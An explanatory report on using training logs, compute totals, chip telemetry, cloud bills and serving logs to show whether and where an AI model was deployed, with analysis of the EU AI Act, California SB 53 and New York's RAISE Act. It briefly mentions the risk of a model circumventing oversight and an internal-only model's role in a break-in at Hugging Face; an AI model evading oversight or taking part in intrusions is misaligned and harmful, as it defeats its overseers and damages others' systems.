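# How Compute and Training Records Can Establish Where and Whether an AI Model Is Deployed

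## What does it mean to deploy an AI model, and what records does it leave?

Deploying an AI model means putting it to use. Researchers call it internal deployment when a developer's own staff use the model, and external deployment when the developer opens it to partners, customers or the public. Many legal duties depend on which type of deployment took place, and some depend on the country where it happened. Regulators can seldom observe a model in use, so they have to infer whether and where it was deployed from records that engineers and accountants keep for their own purposes, such as training logs, chip measurements, lists of user accounts and cloud bills.

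*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Under this definition, external deployment covers access for anyone else, whether free, paid, public or restricted. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead counts any model that does privileged work inside a laboratory, such as AI research or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. This broader definition suits the study of risk, but the narrower one works better for a dispute about access, because a model no longer meets it once it has a single outside user. Statutory definitions also vary.

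A model is stored mostly as a large file of numbers called weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as the strengths of the connections between the model's processing units. Anyone who has a copy can run the model. Training is the computation that sets or changes the weights. Inference is running a finished or partly trained model to produce output. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how laboratories divide their computing power, uses "inference" only for serving customers. The wider sense is safer when reading records, because an employee's request sets off the same computation as a customer's, and the narrower sense leaves no word for it. Engineers count computation in FLOP, single floating-point operations such as one multiplication of two numbers. Cloud companies usually charge for it in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one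 AI chip that a customer reserves or uses for an hour.

This question matters because developers may start keeping their strongest models to themselves. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios based on more than two dozen sources, describes a debate at the two companies over whether to stop releasing future frontier models and deploy them only internally. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Unreleased models already have large effects outside the companies that hold them. Mills's examples include a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

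### From raw data to public release

The running example is a fictional developer with 10,000 AI chips and 2,000 staff. It is training a language model on 10 trillion tokens, the word fragments into which software splits text. The model has 100 billion active parameters, which are the weights used to process each token.

Engineers first collect text for the training data, remove duplicates and filter what remains. A real model, Claude Mythos Preview, is useful to consider alongside the fictional one because Anthropic published dates for several steps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model lists a web crawler, deduplication and automatic classifiers for the data stage.

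Pre-training comes next. It is the first stage of training and usually uses the most compute. The chips pass text through the model, compare its predictions with the actual text, and adjust the weights. By a common rule of thumb, this takes six FLOP per active parameter per token, which for the fictional model gives 6 × 100 billion × 10 trillion, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP. This is a modest run by current standards. The largest runs likely passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. That is about seventeen times the fictional model's total. If each of the 10,000 chips sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the run takes a little over 17 days and uses about 4.2 million chip-hours.

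The training job periodically saves the current weights to disk. Engineers call each copy a checkpoint or snapshot, and they make them mainly to avoid losing the whole run in a crash. At two bytes per weight, the fictional model's active weights alone take up 200 gigabytes. Every checkpoint can be run, though early ones perform poorly, so a usable version can exist well before training ends, and dozens of versions can exist at once.

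In post-training, the developer refines the model on smaller sets of examples and through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training software rewards the good ones. Post-training and the testing done alongside it both involve a lot of inference, although nobody is relying on the answers for ordinary work yet. Engineers then combine the model with filters, tools and a chat window to make a product. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that OpenAI built around several models, including GPT-5.

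Staff may start using a model before training and testing are over. Anthropic gave employees snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during late-stage training, and OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public. Pistillo (2025) cites both cases in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* and notes that a model can also be used only internally for its entire life. Anthropic opened Claude Mythos Preview to its staff on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour internal review that it had never previously required before giving staff access.

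The developer may then release the model to a limited group. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside testers, including government organisations, and announced in April 2026 that a small number of partners would have it for defensive cybersecurity, with no general release. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered the model to an initial allow-list of organisations from a single group of data centres in northern Virginia, according to its *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). Anthropic extended the partner programme to roughly 150 more organisations, according to a notice listed on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. Under Kwon and Casper's definition, a model is no longer purely internal once outside testers have access, but Pistillo cites other researchers who still call a model internal when a few outside experts have access.

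A developer can release a model to the public through a website or app, through an interface that lets customers' own software send requests, or by offering the weights for download. Once the weights are downloaded, the developer can't see most use, because other people run the model on other machines. Whether a model is public can also depend on its configuration. In June 2026, Anthropic released one new model as Fable 5, with extra safeguards for general use, and as Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted for a few trusted partners.

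### Four facts that need separate proof

Suppose a regulator alleges that customers in Germany used the fictional developer's model in March, and the developer replies that the model was an internal prototype at the time. The dispute involves four questions of fact: whether the model existed in March, whether it was running, who was using it, and where.

Weights on a disk establish that a model exists, but they can sit unused for years. A model can also run at full load when its only user is the developer's own test software. Other users may be employees, testers, partners or strangers, and the chips do the same work for all of them. A model's location can mean where its chips are or where its users are. The Virginia location in AWS's notice is where the chips were, but staff at an organisation on the allow-list could have sent requests from another continent.

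If a customer in Berlin can show an authentic answer from the model, then the model existed and was running when it produced that answer. Inferring that a model was deployed from a large training run, or that it has paying customers from busy chips, requires separate evidence.

### The records and who holds them

Cloud companies were collecting much of the relevant evidence before regulators took an interest in it. For *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) read the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed several of them. They found that providers routinely kept customers' names, billing addresses, card details and IP addresses, along with the hardware each customer had rented and for how many hours. Providers also measured power use and traffic between machines to keep their clusters working properly, and some recorded how heavily individual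 chips and their memory were used. By design, they could not normally keep or inspect the customer's code and data. A cloud company may therefore know exactly how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but have no record of which model the chips ran.

The layers also differ in reliability. Heim and colleagues judged that customers could fake much of the identity information but would find it highly difficult or impossible to alter the billing data. They wrote as a US executive order was beginning to require cloud companies to report some of their activity. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the companies still have commercial reasons to keep the data. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates billing records and similar data as usable for oversight today.

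A model's development and use can leave nine main kinds of record.

| Record | Usual holder | What a reader can take directly from it | What a reader can only infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-run log | Developer | Times, settings, machines, progress, moments at which the job saved weights | That this run produced the model in dispute; any later use |
| Job-scheduler record | Whoever operates the cluster | User, account, job name, machines, start and end | What the job computed |
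| Saved weights with dates | Developer or its storage provider | A file of a certain size, with a recorded date | Whether anyone ran it, and for whom |
| Chip telemetry | Data-centre operator or cloud company | Power draw, chip and memory activity | Whether the work was training or inference |
| Serving log | Developer, or a cloud company that resells access | Account, time, model version, amount of text | The person behind the account, their employer and location |
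| Access permissions | Developer or reseller | Which accounts could reach the model, and from when | Whether they used it |
| Network transfer log | Cloud company or network operator | Amount of data, time, sending and receiving addresses | Whether the data were weights, answers or ordinary files |
| Cloud bill | Cloud company and its customer | Account, service, period, charge, region | The model, the task and the users |
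| Contract | The parties to it | Who promised which service to whom, and on what terms | Whether anyone delivered or used the service |

These records need careful reading. Slurm, for example, is a common job scheduler, the software that assigns work to the machines in a shared cluster. According to SchedMD's *sacct*, the manual for Slurm's accounting command, it can report each job's user, account, machines, times and energy use. The manual also says that some systems gather incomplete measurements and that the command prints a zero where data are missing. The energy figure is accurate only if the job had its machines to itself. When several records share a job number, perhaps because the job was requeued, the command shows only the latest unless the reader asks for duplicates. Slurm documentation distributed by Debian describes a setting that turns off the collection of usage measurements.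 A zero in a Slurm report may therefore come from the cluster's configuration, so an investigator would want the settings file too.

Cloud bills are easier to compare because FOCUS (2026), an open specification now in version 1.4, gives providers a common format for cost and usage data. Flexera, which sells cloud cost management software, describes the region column as the physical region where a resource was consumed, so the column is direct evidence of at least where the hardware is. Cost data is a less reliable guide to how much compute was used. The billed cost that the AI cloud company Nebius exports already includes discounts, according to its *FOCUS fields*, so converting that cost to chip-hours requires knowing the price the customer negotiated.

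Serving logs and access permissions come closest to showing who used a model, but they are also the hardest records for outsiders to get. According to Kwon and Casper, external access passes through metered and logged interfaces and is noticed by users, journalists and competitors, while internal use gives outsiders no signals. Staff requests can also leave logs, but often only the developer has them. Charnock and colleagues found no standard procedure for reporting on internal use. They suggest that developers disclose roughly how many employees have access, how senior those employees are, and what share of internal inference, measured in FLOP, chip-hours or tokens, goes to models doing privileged work.

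The records available to an investigator therefore depend largely on who owns the chips. If the fictional developer rents its 10,000 chips, a cloud company holds its own bills, telemetry and transfer records, which an investigator can compare with the developer's versions. If the developer owns the data centre, there is no cloud bill and the developer holds nearly all the records itself. An outsider would have little to start from beyond the electricity supplier's meter readings, the network operator's traffic data, and any contracts and invoices customers had kept. According to Ansari, the main weakness of provider records is that they leave out chips on a company's own premises and nobody adds them up across providers.

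## Which uses of a model count as deployment in law?

Whether these records show that a company deployed a model depends on which law applies, because each law ties its duties to a different event. Under the EU AI Act, the key events are placing a model or system on the market and putting a system into service. In California, it is giving a third party access. California and New York also impose duties on developers for internal use, so a developer can have duties there even if no outsider has used the model.

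### Placing on the market and putting into service

The EU AI Act distinguishes models from systems. A model becomes a system once it has further components, such as a user interface (*Recital 97*, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act). The fictional developer's weights are a model, and the weights together with the chat window that staff type into are a system. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) points out that even a demonstration on a website can count as a system.

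Article 3 of the Act defines three events:

- Making available on the market means supplying a system or a general-purpose model to the Union market, for use there or for distribution, "in the course of a commercial activity". The supply can be paid or free.
- Placing on the market means making a system or a general-purpose model available on the Union market for the first time.
- Putting into service means supplying a system for its first use, for its intended purpose, either directly to a deployer or for the provider's own use in the Union.

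The third definition covers systems only. The Act defines a "deployer" as any person or body that uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. This is narrower than what engineers mean by "deploy". A company whose staff use its own system can therefore be both provider and deployer. These definitions appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation of July 2026, left them unchanged.

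To prove that a company placed a model on the market, an investigator has to show that the company supplied it for the Union market in the course of a commercial activity, and when it first did so. The price and the company's home country are irrelevant.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give nine examples. In eight, outsiders get the model, or a product containing it, for the first time through a software library, a programming interface, a public download, a physical copy, a cloud service, a copy on their own machines, a web chatbot or a mobile app. In the ninth, the provider uses the model without giving outsiders access, for internal processes that either are essential to a product or service it offers third parties or affect people's rights in the Union.

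The Commission enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models and bases its enforcement on these guidelines. The guidelines do not bind providers, however, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

A developer can also place a model on the Union market without dealing with anyone there. If it supplies the model to a company outside the Union, and that company builds the model into a system and sells the system in the Union, the Commission treats the model as placed on the Union market when the system is sold. The original developer counts as the model's provider unless it has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the Union, in which case the company that built the system becomes the provider. A contract can therefore shift the provider's duties to that company, even though the model still reached the Union.

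A model is placed on the market only once, so it also matters what counts as one model. In the European Commission's view, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, and everything the provider later develops from that run is the same model. Suppose the fictional developer released a version in January, trained it further, and gave the result to staff in March. On this view, the March version is a later stage of a model already on the market, and the provider's duties still cover it even though no customer has seen it. If the March version came from a new pre-training run, the investigator would have to prove market placement again. The investigator can use training logs and dated checkpoints to show which run a version came from.

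### What the Act leaves out

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a system or model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. At first sight, applying it only requires establishing whether the work came before deployment.

Internal use makes that date hard to determine. In a system card passage quoted by Pistillo, Anthropic describes its staff's early access to Claude Opus 4.6 as "provisional internal use and evaluation", with "increasingly broad uptake" over time. If this was testing, the exclusion could have lasted until public release, but if it put a system into service, the exclusion ended when staff first used the system for its intended purpose. A serving log would show when the first request was made, but to tell which description is right, an investigator would also need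 to know whether staff were checking the answers or relying on them.

Pistillo adds that it is unclear whether the exclusion covers only planning and experiments or also pre-training and post-training. Some duties, however, can begin before training has finished. For example, the European Commission expects providers to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold for systemic risk.

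Article 2(6) excludes a system or model only if the provider both specifically built it and put it into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. The Act does not define scientific research, but Recital 25 contrasts it with product-oriented research, which the Act covers once the resulting system goes into service.

Pistillo distinguishes the two kinds of research by borrowing from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which also separates them. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product research aims to develop a product and can run at full production scale. This suggests judging AI research by its scale and purpose. Training a model to misbehave in order to study the fault in a controlled setting would probably count as scientific research. So might OpenAI's work training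 models with most of their weights forced to zero to make their internal workings easier to trace. Work to make AI chips run more efficiently would not, because it serves the developer's products.

Pistillo acknowledges that both criteria, scale and purpose, have problems. The Large Hadron Collider is scientific research on an enormous scale, and the EU's data protection law describes scientific research broadly, including privately funded work, without mentioning scale. Purpose is hard to determine because a method that begins as pure research may end up in the next product. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), which summarizes an earlier version of Pistillo's analysis, accepts that the Commission may decide to include very large projects.

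Even a generous definition would rarely cover a general-purpose model, because staff use such a model for several purposes, such as coding, legal work and recruitment. However, Article 2(6) refers to systems "or" models, so a developer could argue that a system it built solely for science qualifies even if the model inside it does not. Pistillo treats that as an open question.

The preamble to the EU AI Act contains a further exception for some internal uses. Under Recital 97, the duties on models should "in any case" not apply when a provider uses its own model for "purely internal processes", as long as those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect the rights of natural persons. The recital doesn't explain what makes a process essential.

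The next sentence of the recital adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject" to the relevant duties. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP of training compute, so the fictional model, at 6 × 10^24, falls below the threshold. Many of the strongest models that companies might choose not to release would exceed it.

### The dispute over internal use

Pistillo calls it an open question whether the Act reaches a system that only its developer's staff use, but sets out four ways in which it could:

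1. The developer puts the system into service "for own use in the Union", for example by giving staff in a European office access.
2. The developer places the system on the market, if supplying something "in the course of a commercial activity" includes supplying it to one's own business.
3. The developer, or its staff in the Union, uses the system and so counts as a deployer located there.
4. The developer runs the system abroad, and staff in the Union use its output, such as research results.

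The argument from own use is the strongest because the definition expressly includes own use. The market argument is much weaker. It relies on the Commission's general guide to product rules, which describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and on a deforestation regulation that includes use in a trader's own business. Pistillo concedes that the market argument stretches the natural meaning of placing something on the market and would leave little difference between that and putting it into service.

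Bringing a system within the Act's scope may achieve little by itself, because many of the Act's requirements for systems apply only to high-risk ones. The duties on general-purpose models matter more for an internal coding assistant, but the text less clearly extends them to internal use. Article 2(1)(a) applies to providers that place such models on the market and does not mention putting them into service. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, also treats market placement as a precondition. Some internal uses may still be covered, because the meaning of market placement is disputed. Freshfields, another law firm, lists essential internal processes among the Commission's examples of market placement.

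Pistillo's main reply relies on another sentence in Recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into the provider's own system and puts that system into service. Most models in internal use are already part of a system, because staff usually need an interface to work with them, and a model that helps with research also needs tools, data and permission to run code. Pistillo also argues that excluding these models would be odd, because the Act would then cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones.

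The exception for purely internal processes poses a difficulty for Pistillo's argument. It comes immediately after the sentence Pistillo relies on, and its words "in any case" suggest that it limits the integration rule. Pistillo quotes the exception in a footnote but does not build its conditions into the argument. Pistillo also cites the Commission's ninth example as covering a model used for "internal processes" but leaves out the conditions attached to it. The full example supports covering only some internal uses.

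According to the case law that Pistillo cites, a recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override one. The integration rule and the exception both come from Recital 97, so a court that gave the recital little weight would weaken both sides' arguments.

The best reading of the current text is that a general-purpose model can fall under the Act without being released if its provider has built it into a system in use in the Union and that use either is essential to a product or affects people's rights. Models with systemic risk may be covered even when neither condition holds, depending on how much weight a court gives to "always". Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, similarly warns companies not to assume that a model kept in-house is out of scope. Andrš raises the question because OpenAI found that an internal-only research model had the broadest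 confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in.

### California and New York

As enacted, *California SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. It excludes access given to a third party primarily to develop or evaluate the model. An investigator therefore has to prove both that someone outside the company had access and what that access was mainly for.

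According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), developers must publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must also publish a safety framework that covers how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. A large developer can't avoid this second duty by showing that it never released the model.

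New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, also expressly addresses internal use. Kwon and Casper found that both this law and California's require quarterly summaries about internal use, and that neither defines "extensively", one of the terms that trigger duties. A log might show that 400 of the fictional developer's 2,000 staff used a model every day, but neither law sets a figure to compare this with. New York requires developers to register, which California does not, but its law applies only in New York. Kwon and Casper's comparison dates from January 2026, a month after New York's law was signed. Anyone applying either statute should therefore check for later amendments and for any federal law that displaces it.

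Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in these laws, the EU's rules and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025. One gap is unclear scope, most plainly in the federal bill, whose enforcement provisions apply only when a developer releases a system externally.

Another gap is that the laws rely on assessments at particular moments, while internal systems can change continuously. Public products have version numbers and release dates, but an internal model may receive new training data every week and gain access to new tools in between, with no obvious point at which it becomes a modified model. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, providers decide which changes are material enough to require a new assessment. Neither state law specifies which changes require an updated disclosure between reporting periods.

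Regulators still lack information. The EU's code requires a detailed report when a provider places a model with systemic risk on the market, but for internal systems the main document is a high-level safety framework. California and New York receive summaries of risk assessments without the underlying data, and neither has an independent way to verify them. A quarterly summary therefore shows only what a developer told the state, and an investigator would need serving logs or staff testimony to check it. Under the federal bill, regulators could demand code, data and weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask.

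### Three cases

Suppose the fictional developer is based in California, has an office in Berlin and sells software to European customers. For the American laws, assume a larger model that meets their size thresholds.

In the first case, staff write code with an unreleased model. If engineers in Berlin use it, the developer has probably put a system into service for its own use in the Union. Whether the duties on models apply then depends largely on whether the coding is essential to the software the company sells. That would be hard to deny at a company as reliant on AI as Anthropic. Kwon and Casper report that its chief executive put the share of its internal code written by AI at about 90%. Denying it would be easier if staff used the model only for throwaway scripts. The most useful evidence would be a record of which code the model wrote and whether it went into the product. If only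 staff in California have access, the Berlin office may still be using the model's output, which supports the fourth of Pistillo's arguments. Under California's law, the developer hasn't deployed the model, because no third party has access, but its duties on internal use still apply.

In the second case, a model answers customer service messages without the customers knowing. They have no account with it and never see its name. Researchers might call this internal deployment, since only the developer's software can send requests to the model. Under the EU analysis, however, the use fits the Commission's ninth example if the service depends on the model, and if the model also decides on refunds, it may affect customers' rights. The position is less clear if human agents write the replies and consult the model only occasionally. Under the wording of California's statute, it is arguable whether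 a model has been made available for use to customers who exchange messages with it but can't see it, particularly if a human agent passes on the answers. Server records linking customer messages to model requests would show how direct the connection was.

In the third case, ten outside firms try the model for free for two months. The EU definitions set no minimum number of recipients and do not require payment, so supplying the model to firms in the Union for use in their business would probably place it on the market. The developer could argue that this was pre-release testing, but that argument is weaker if the firms used the model in their ordinary work, because the exclusion does not cover real-world testing. In California, the same trial counts as deployment unless its primary purpose was to develop or evaluate the model. Logs can provide evidence of another purpose even if the trial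 is labelled an evaluation in the contract. A few hundred test questions from each firm, followed by written feedback, would suggest that the firms were evaluators, while thousands of requests a day from their live systems, with no feedback, would suggest that they were customers.

The table lists what an investigator would have to prove under each test and the records that bear on it.

| Test | Fact to prove | Records that bear on it |
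|---|---|---|
| EU: placing on the market | First supply for the Union market in a commercial activity | Contracts, access permissions, serving logs, cloud bills |
| EU: putting into service for own use | First use of a system in the Union for its intended purpose | Staff access permissions, serving logs, internal instructions |
| EU: same model as one already released | Both versions come from one large pre-training run | Training-run logs, dated checkpoints |
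| EU: output used in the Union | People in the Union used what the system produced | Transfer logs, code and document histories |
| EU: development exclusion | The work came before market placement or service and was not real-world testing | Test plans, dated access permissions, serving logs |
| EU: scientific research exclusion | Science was the only purpose of both building and using it | Project plans, job-scheduler records, serving logs |
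| EU: purely internal processes | No product or service depended on the use, and it affected nobody's rights | Records of which software called the model, product documentation |
| California: deployment | A third party had access, and not mainly to develop or evaluate the model | Contracts, outside accounts, serving logs, feedback reports |
| California and New York: internal use | How widely staff used the model, and for what | Staff permissions, serving logs, quarterly summaries |

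## What do training logs and compute totals prove?

A developer's legal duties often depend on the size of its model as well as on how people use it. The EU and California both measure size by training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to produce the model. An investigator can calculate this total from the model's design or from the hardware that trained it, and a training-run log usually contains most of the inputs for either method. The total is good evidence of which legal thresholds a model crosses, but weak evidence of whether anyone outside the company ever used it.

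### Two ways to calculate training compute

To process one token of training text, the chips perform about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. They then work backwards through the model to find how each weight should change, which takes about four more. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, set out this reasoning behind the six-FLOP rule of thumb:

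training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For the fictional model, this gives 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

The formula leaves out some work, mainly the comparisons a model makes between the tokens of a long text, but this seldom changes the total much. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compared the simple formula's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. A model trained mostly on very long texts would need the detailed calculation.

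A more serious mistake is to use the total parameter count for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Many recent models have this design. If a model has 500 billion parameters but uses only 100 billion per token, putting the larger number into the formula overstates the training compute fivefold.

The hardware calculation requires no knowledge of the model's design:

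training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chips achieved, which falls when they wait for data or for one another. Suppose records show that the fictional developer's 10,000 chips trained the model for 421 hours, or about 4.2 million chip-hours. The European Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100 chip in one of its worked examples. At 40% utilisation, the total is 10,000 × 421 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40, which is again about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

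The two results match because the example has convenient numbers. In practice, utilisation is often the hardest input for an outsider to obtain. Erben and colleagues put it at between 20% and 60% for language models, so the same 4.2 million chip-hours could represent from 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Chips also run about twice as fast when they store each number in 8 bits instead of 16, so an investigator who assumes the wrong format can be out by a further factor of two.

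Comparing the two calculations can reveal errors. Erben and colleagues report that the results typically agree and differ by at most a factor of two, and they suggest treating a more than tenfold gap as evidence that a developer has broken the reporting rules. They also propose a third estimate based on electricity use. If the fictional developer's chips drew an average of one kilowatt each, including cooling, the run would have used about 4.2 gigawatt-hours, and a much lower meter reading would need an explanation.

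They mainly recommend the hardware method for regulation because it is simple and reveals less about how a developer trains its models. However, it can't easily separate different kinds of work. If two jobs share a chip, for example, current tools can't measure how much of the chip each one used. The design method can assign computation to a particular stage of training, but it depends on details that developers often treat as trade secrets.

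### What the European Commission counts

Either calculation can be correct and still give the wrong legal figure, because not everything a developer computes counts. Under the annex to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a provider checking a model against the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk should generally count all computation that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

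| Computation | Does it have to count? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating training data that stays private, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one or uses as its starting point | Yes |
| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave | No |
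| Exploratory research, and failed data-generation experiments whose results the developer discards | No |
| Training a "parent" model whose abilities the developer then passes on to this one (distillation) | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Counting the compute used to generate private synthetic data, meaning training text that a model has written, can put a developer's model over the threshold. Suppose the fictional developor had a model of the same size write 25 trillion tokens, then kept the best tenth as part of its 10 trillion training tokens. Writing a token takes only the two operations per parameter needed for a prediction, so writing them all takes 2 × 10^11 × 2.5 × 10^13 = 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding this to the training run gives 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the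 threshold.

If the developer had been allowed to count only the samples it kept, they would have added 5 × 10^23, bringing the total to 6.5 × 10^24, well below the threshold. The European Commission counts the rejected samples too because the developer had to generate them to find the good ones. If the data had been publicly accessible, none of the compute used to generate it would have counted.

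An investigator who only compared the two calculations could easily miss the data generation. If it ran on the same cluster at similar utilisation, the hardware total would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, while the formula applied to the training run would give 6 × 10^24. These totals differ by a factor of 1.8, and honest estimates can differ by that much. Job-scheduler records would be more useful because they could show separate jobs that ran for weeks before or during training.

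The annex doesn't mention computation lost when a run crashes. Under the general rule, steps the developer later discarded arguably contributed nothing to the finished model, but the hardware calculation includes them unless someone subtracts them. The amounts are usually small. Chips failed about every three hours during the training of Llama 3, but according to an estimate cited by Erben and colleagues, this reduced utilisation by only about 1%.

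Providers may use any estimation method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, but they must document their assumptions. If the fictional developer reports 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could be as high as 7.8 × 10^24, which is still below the threshold. A report of 8 × 10^24 would not establish that the model is below the threshold, because the true figure could be as high as 1.04 × 10^25. The margin allows for uncertainty in the estimate and does not raise the legal threshold.

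### Thresholds in FLOP and in money

The lowest of the main thresholds is 10^23 FLOP. The European Commission uses it as an indication that a model is general-purpose, provided the model can also generate language, or images or video from text. For a model that isn't being assessed for systemic risk, only computation that directly changes the weights counts, so data generation is excluded. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a July note from the law firm Mayer Brown, still lists the threshold as current. The threshold is not conclusive, because a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, and an unusually versatile model below 10^23 FLOP may be.

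Crossing 10^23 FLOP creates duties only if the provider also places the model on the Union market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must then keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some of these duties don't apply to open-source models. The technical documentation covers computing resources and energy use, so an investigator may be able to start from the developer's own figures.

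Once a model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the European Commission and then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The provider can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk, but it has to supply the evidence. The Commission can enforce these duties with fines from 2 August 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

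The provider has to estimate its total before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider should include the figure, to two significant digits, and the estimation method in its notification. If it is below, the provider has to keep monitoring the total throughout the model's life, because later training can push it over. The fictional model could start at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and exceed the threshold through fine-tuning a year later.

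A company that modifies another company's model normally becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the fictional model, that means more than 2 × 10^24 FLOP. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, it should use a third of 10^23 FLOP as the threshold or, for a model with systemic risk, a third of 10^25 FLOP. Its training log can therefore be legally important even if it only adapted the model.

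The EU thresholds may change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold. An investigator should therefore check which figure was in force when the disputed events took place.

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training such a model, even if it never releases it, but it has to publish a transparency report only if it releases the model. The fictional model used 6 × 10^24 FLOP, far too little for these rules to apply.

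SB 53 also sets a revenue threshold. A frontier developer counts as large, and takes on further duties, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Company accounts can show whether a developer passed that threshold, but cloud bills are of little help.

Cloud bills would matter more under a threshold based on the cost of training. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 also used a $100 million threshold, before amendments brought it closer to the law California later enacted.

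Even then, a bill might not have been enough, because SB 1047 would have valued computation at average market prices and a bill shows what one customer paid. At an assumed market price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the fictional run would be valued at about $10.5 million, even if a discount had halved the bill. An investigator applying such a test would need the number of chip-hours from the bill and the market price from another source.

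### What a training-run log contains

A training log usually begins with the job's settings, including the model's size, the number format, the data files and the number of tokens processed per step. The training software then adds a line every few steps with the time, step number, speed and loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are. Other lines record saved weights, errors and restarts.

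These entries are enough to reconstruct the compute total. If each step of the fictional run processes 16 million tokens, the run needs 625,000 steps to process 10 trillion tokens, or about one step every 2.4 seconds over 421 hours. An investigator can check this pace against the times in the log and the number of chips in the scheduler's records. If the log showed the run finishing in five days, each of the 10,000 chips would have needed to perform about 1.4 × 10^15 operations per second. That is faster than the H100's 16-bit peak, so at least one of the figures would be wrong.

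| Log entry | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end times | When the job ran, and for how long | Whether the model was finished or the job simply stopped |
| Machine names and chip types | How many chips took part, and their peak speed | What else those chips did |
| Model settings | The parameter count and number format for the calculations | How well the model performs |
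| Data files and token counts | How much text the model processed, and under which file names | What the files contained |
| Loss over time | That the model was learning | Whether it was good enough to use |
| Saved weights | That a version existed by a certain time | Whether anyone ever ran it |
| Restarts | Which saved version the job continued from | Who decided to continue, and why, unless staff left notes |

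The restart entries are particularly useful for tracing a model's history. A new pre-training run normally begins with random weights, while a continued run or a fine-tuning job loads saved weights and often records the file name. An investigator can follow these file names back from a version that staff used in March to the run that began it, and so tell whether the European Commission would treat it as a new model.

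Restarts also make training steps harder to count. If a job crashes at step 100,000 and its last saved weights date from step 99,000, it has to repeat 1,000 steps. Someone who adds up every line in the log will count those steps twice.

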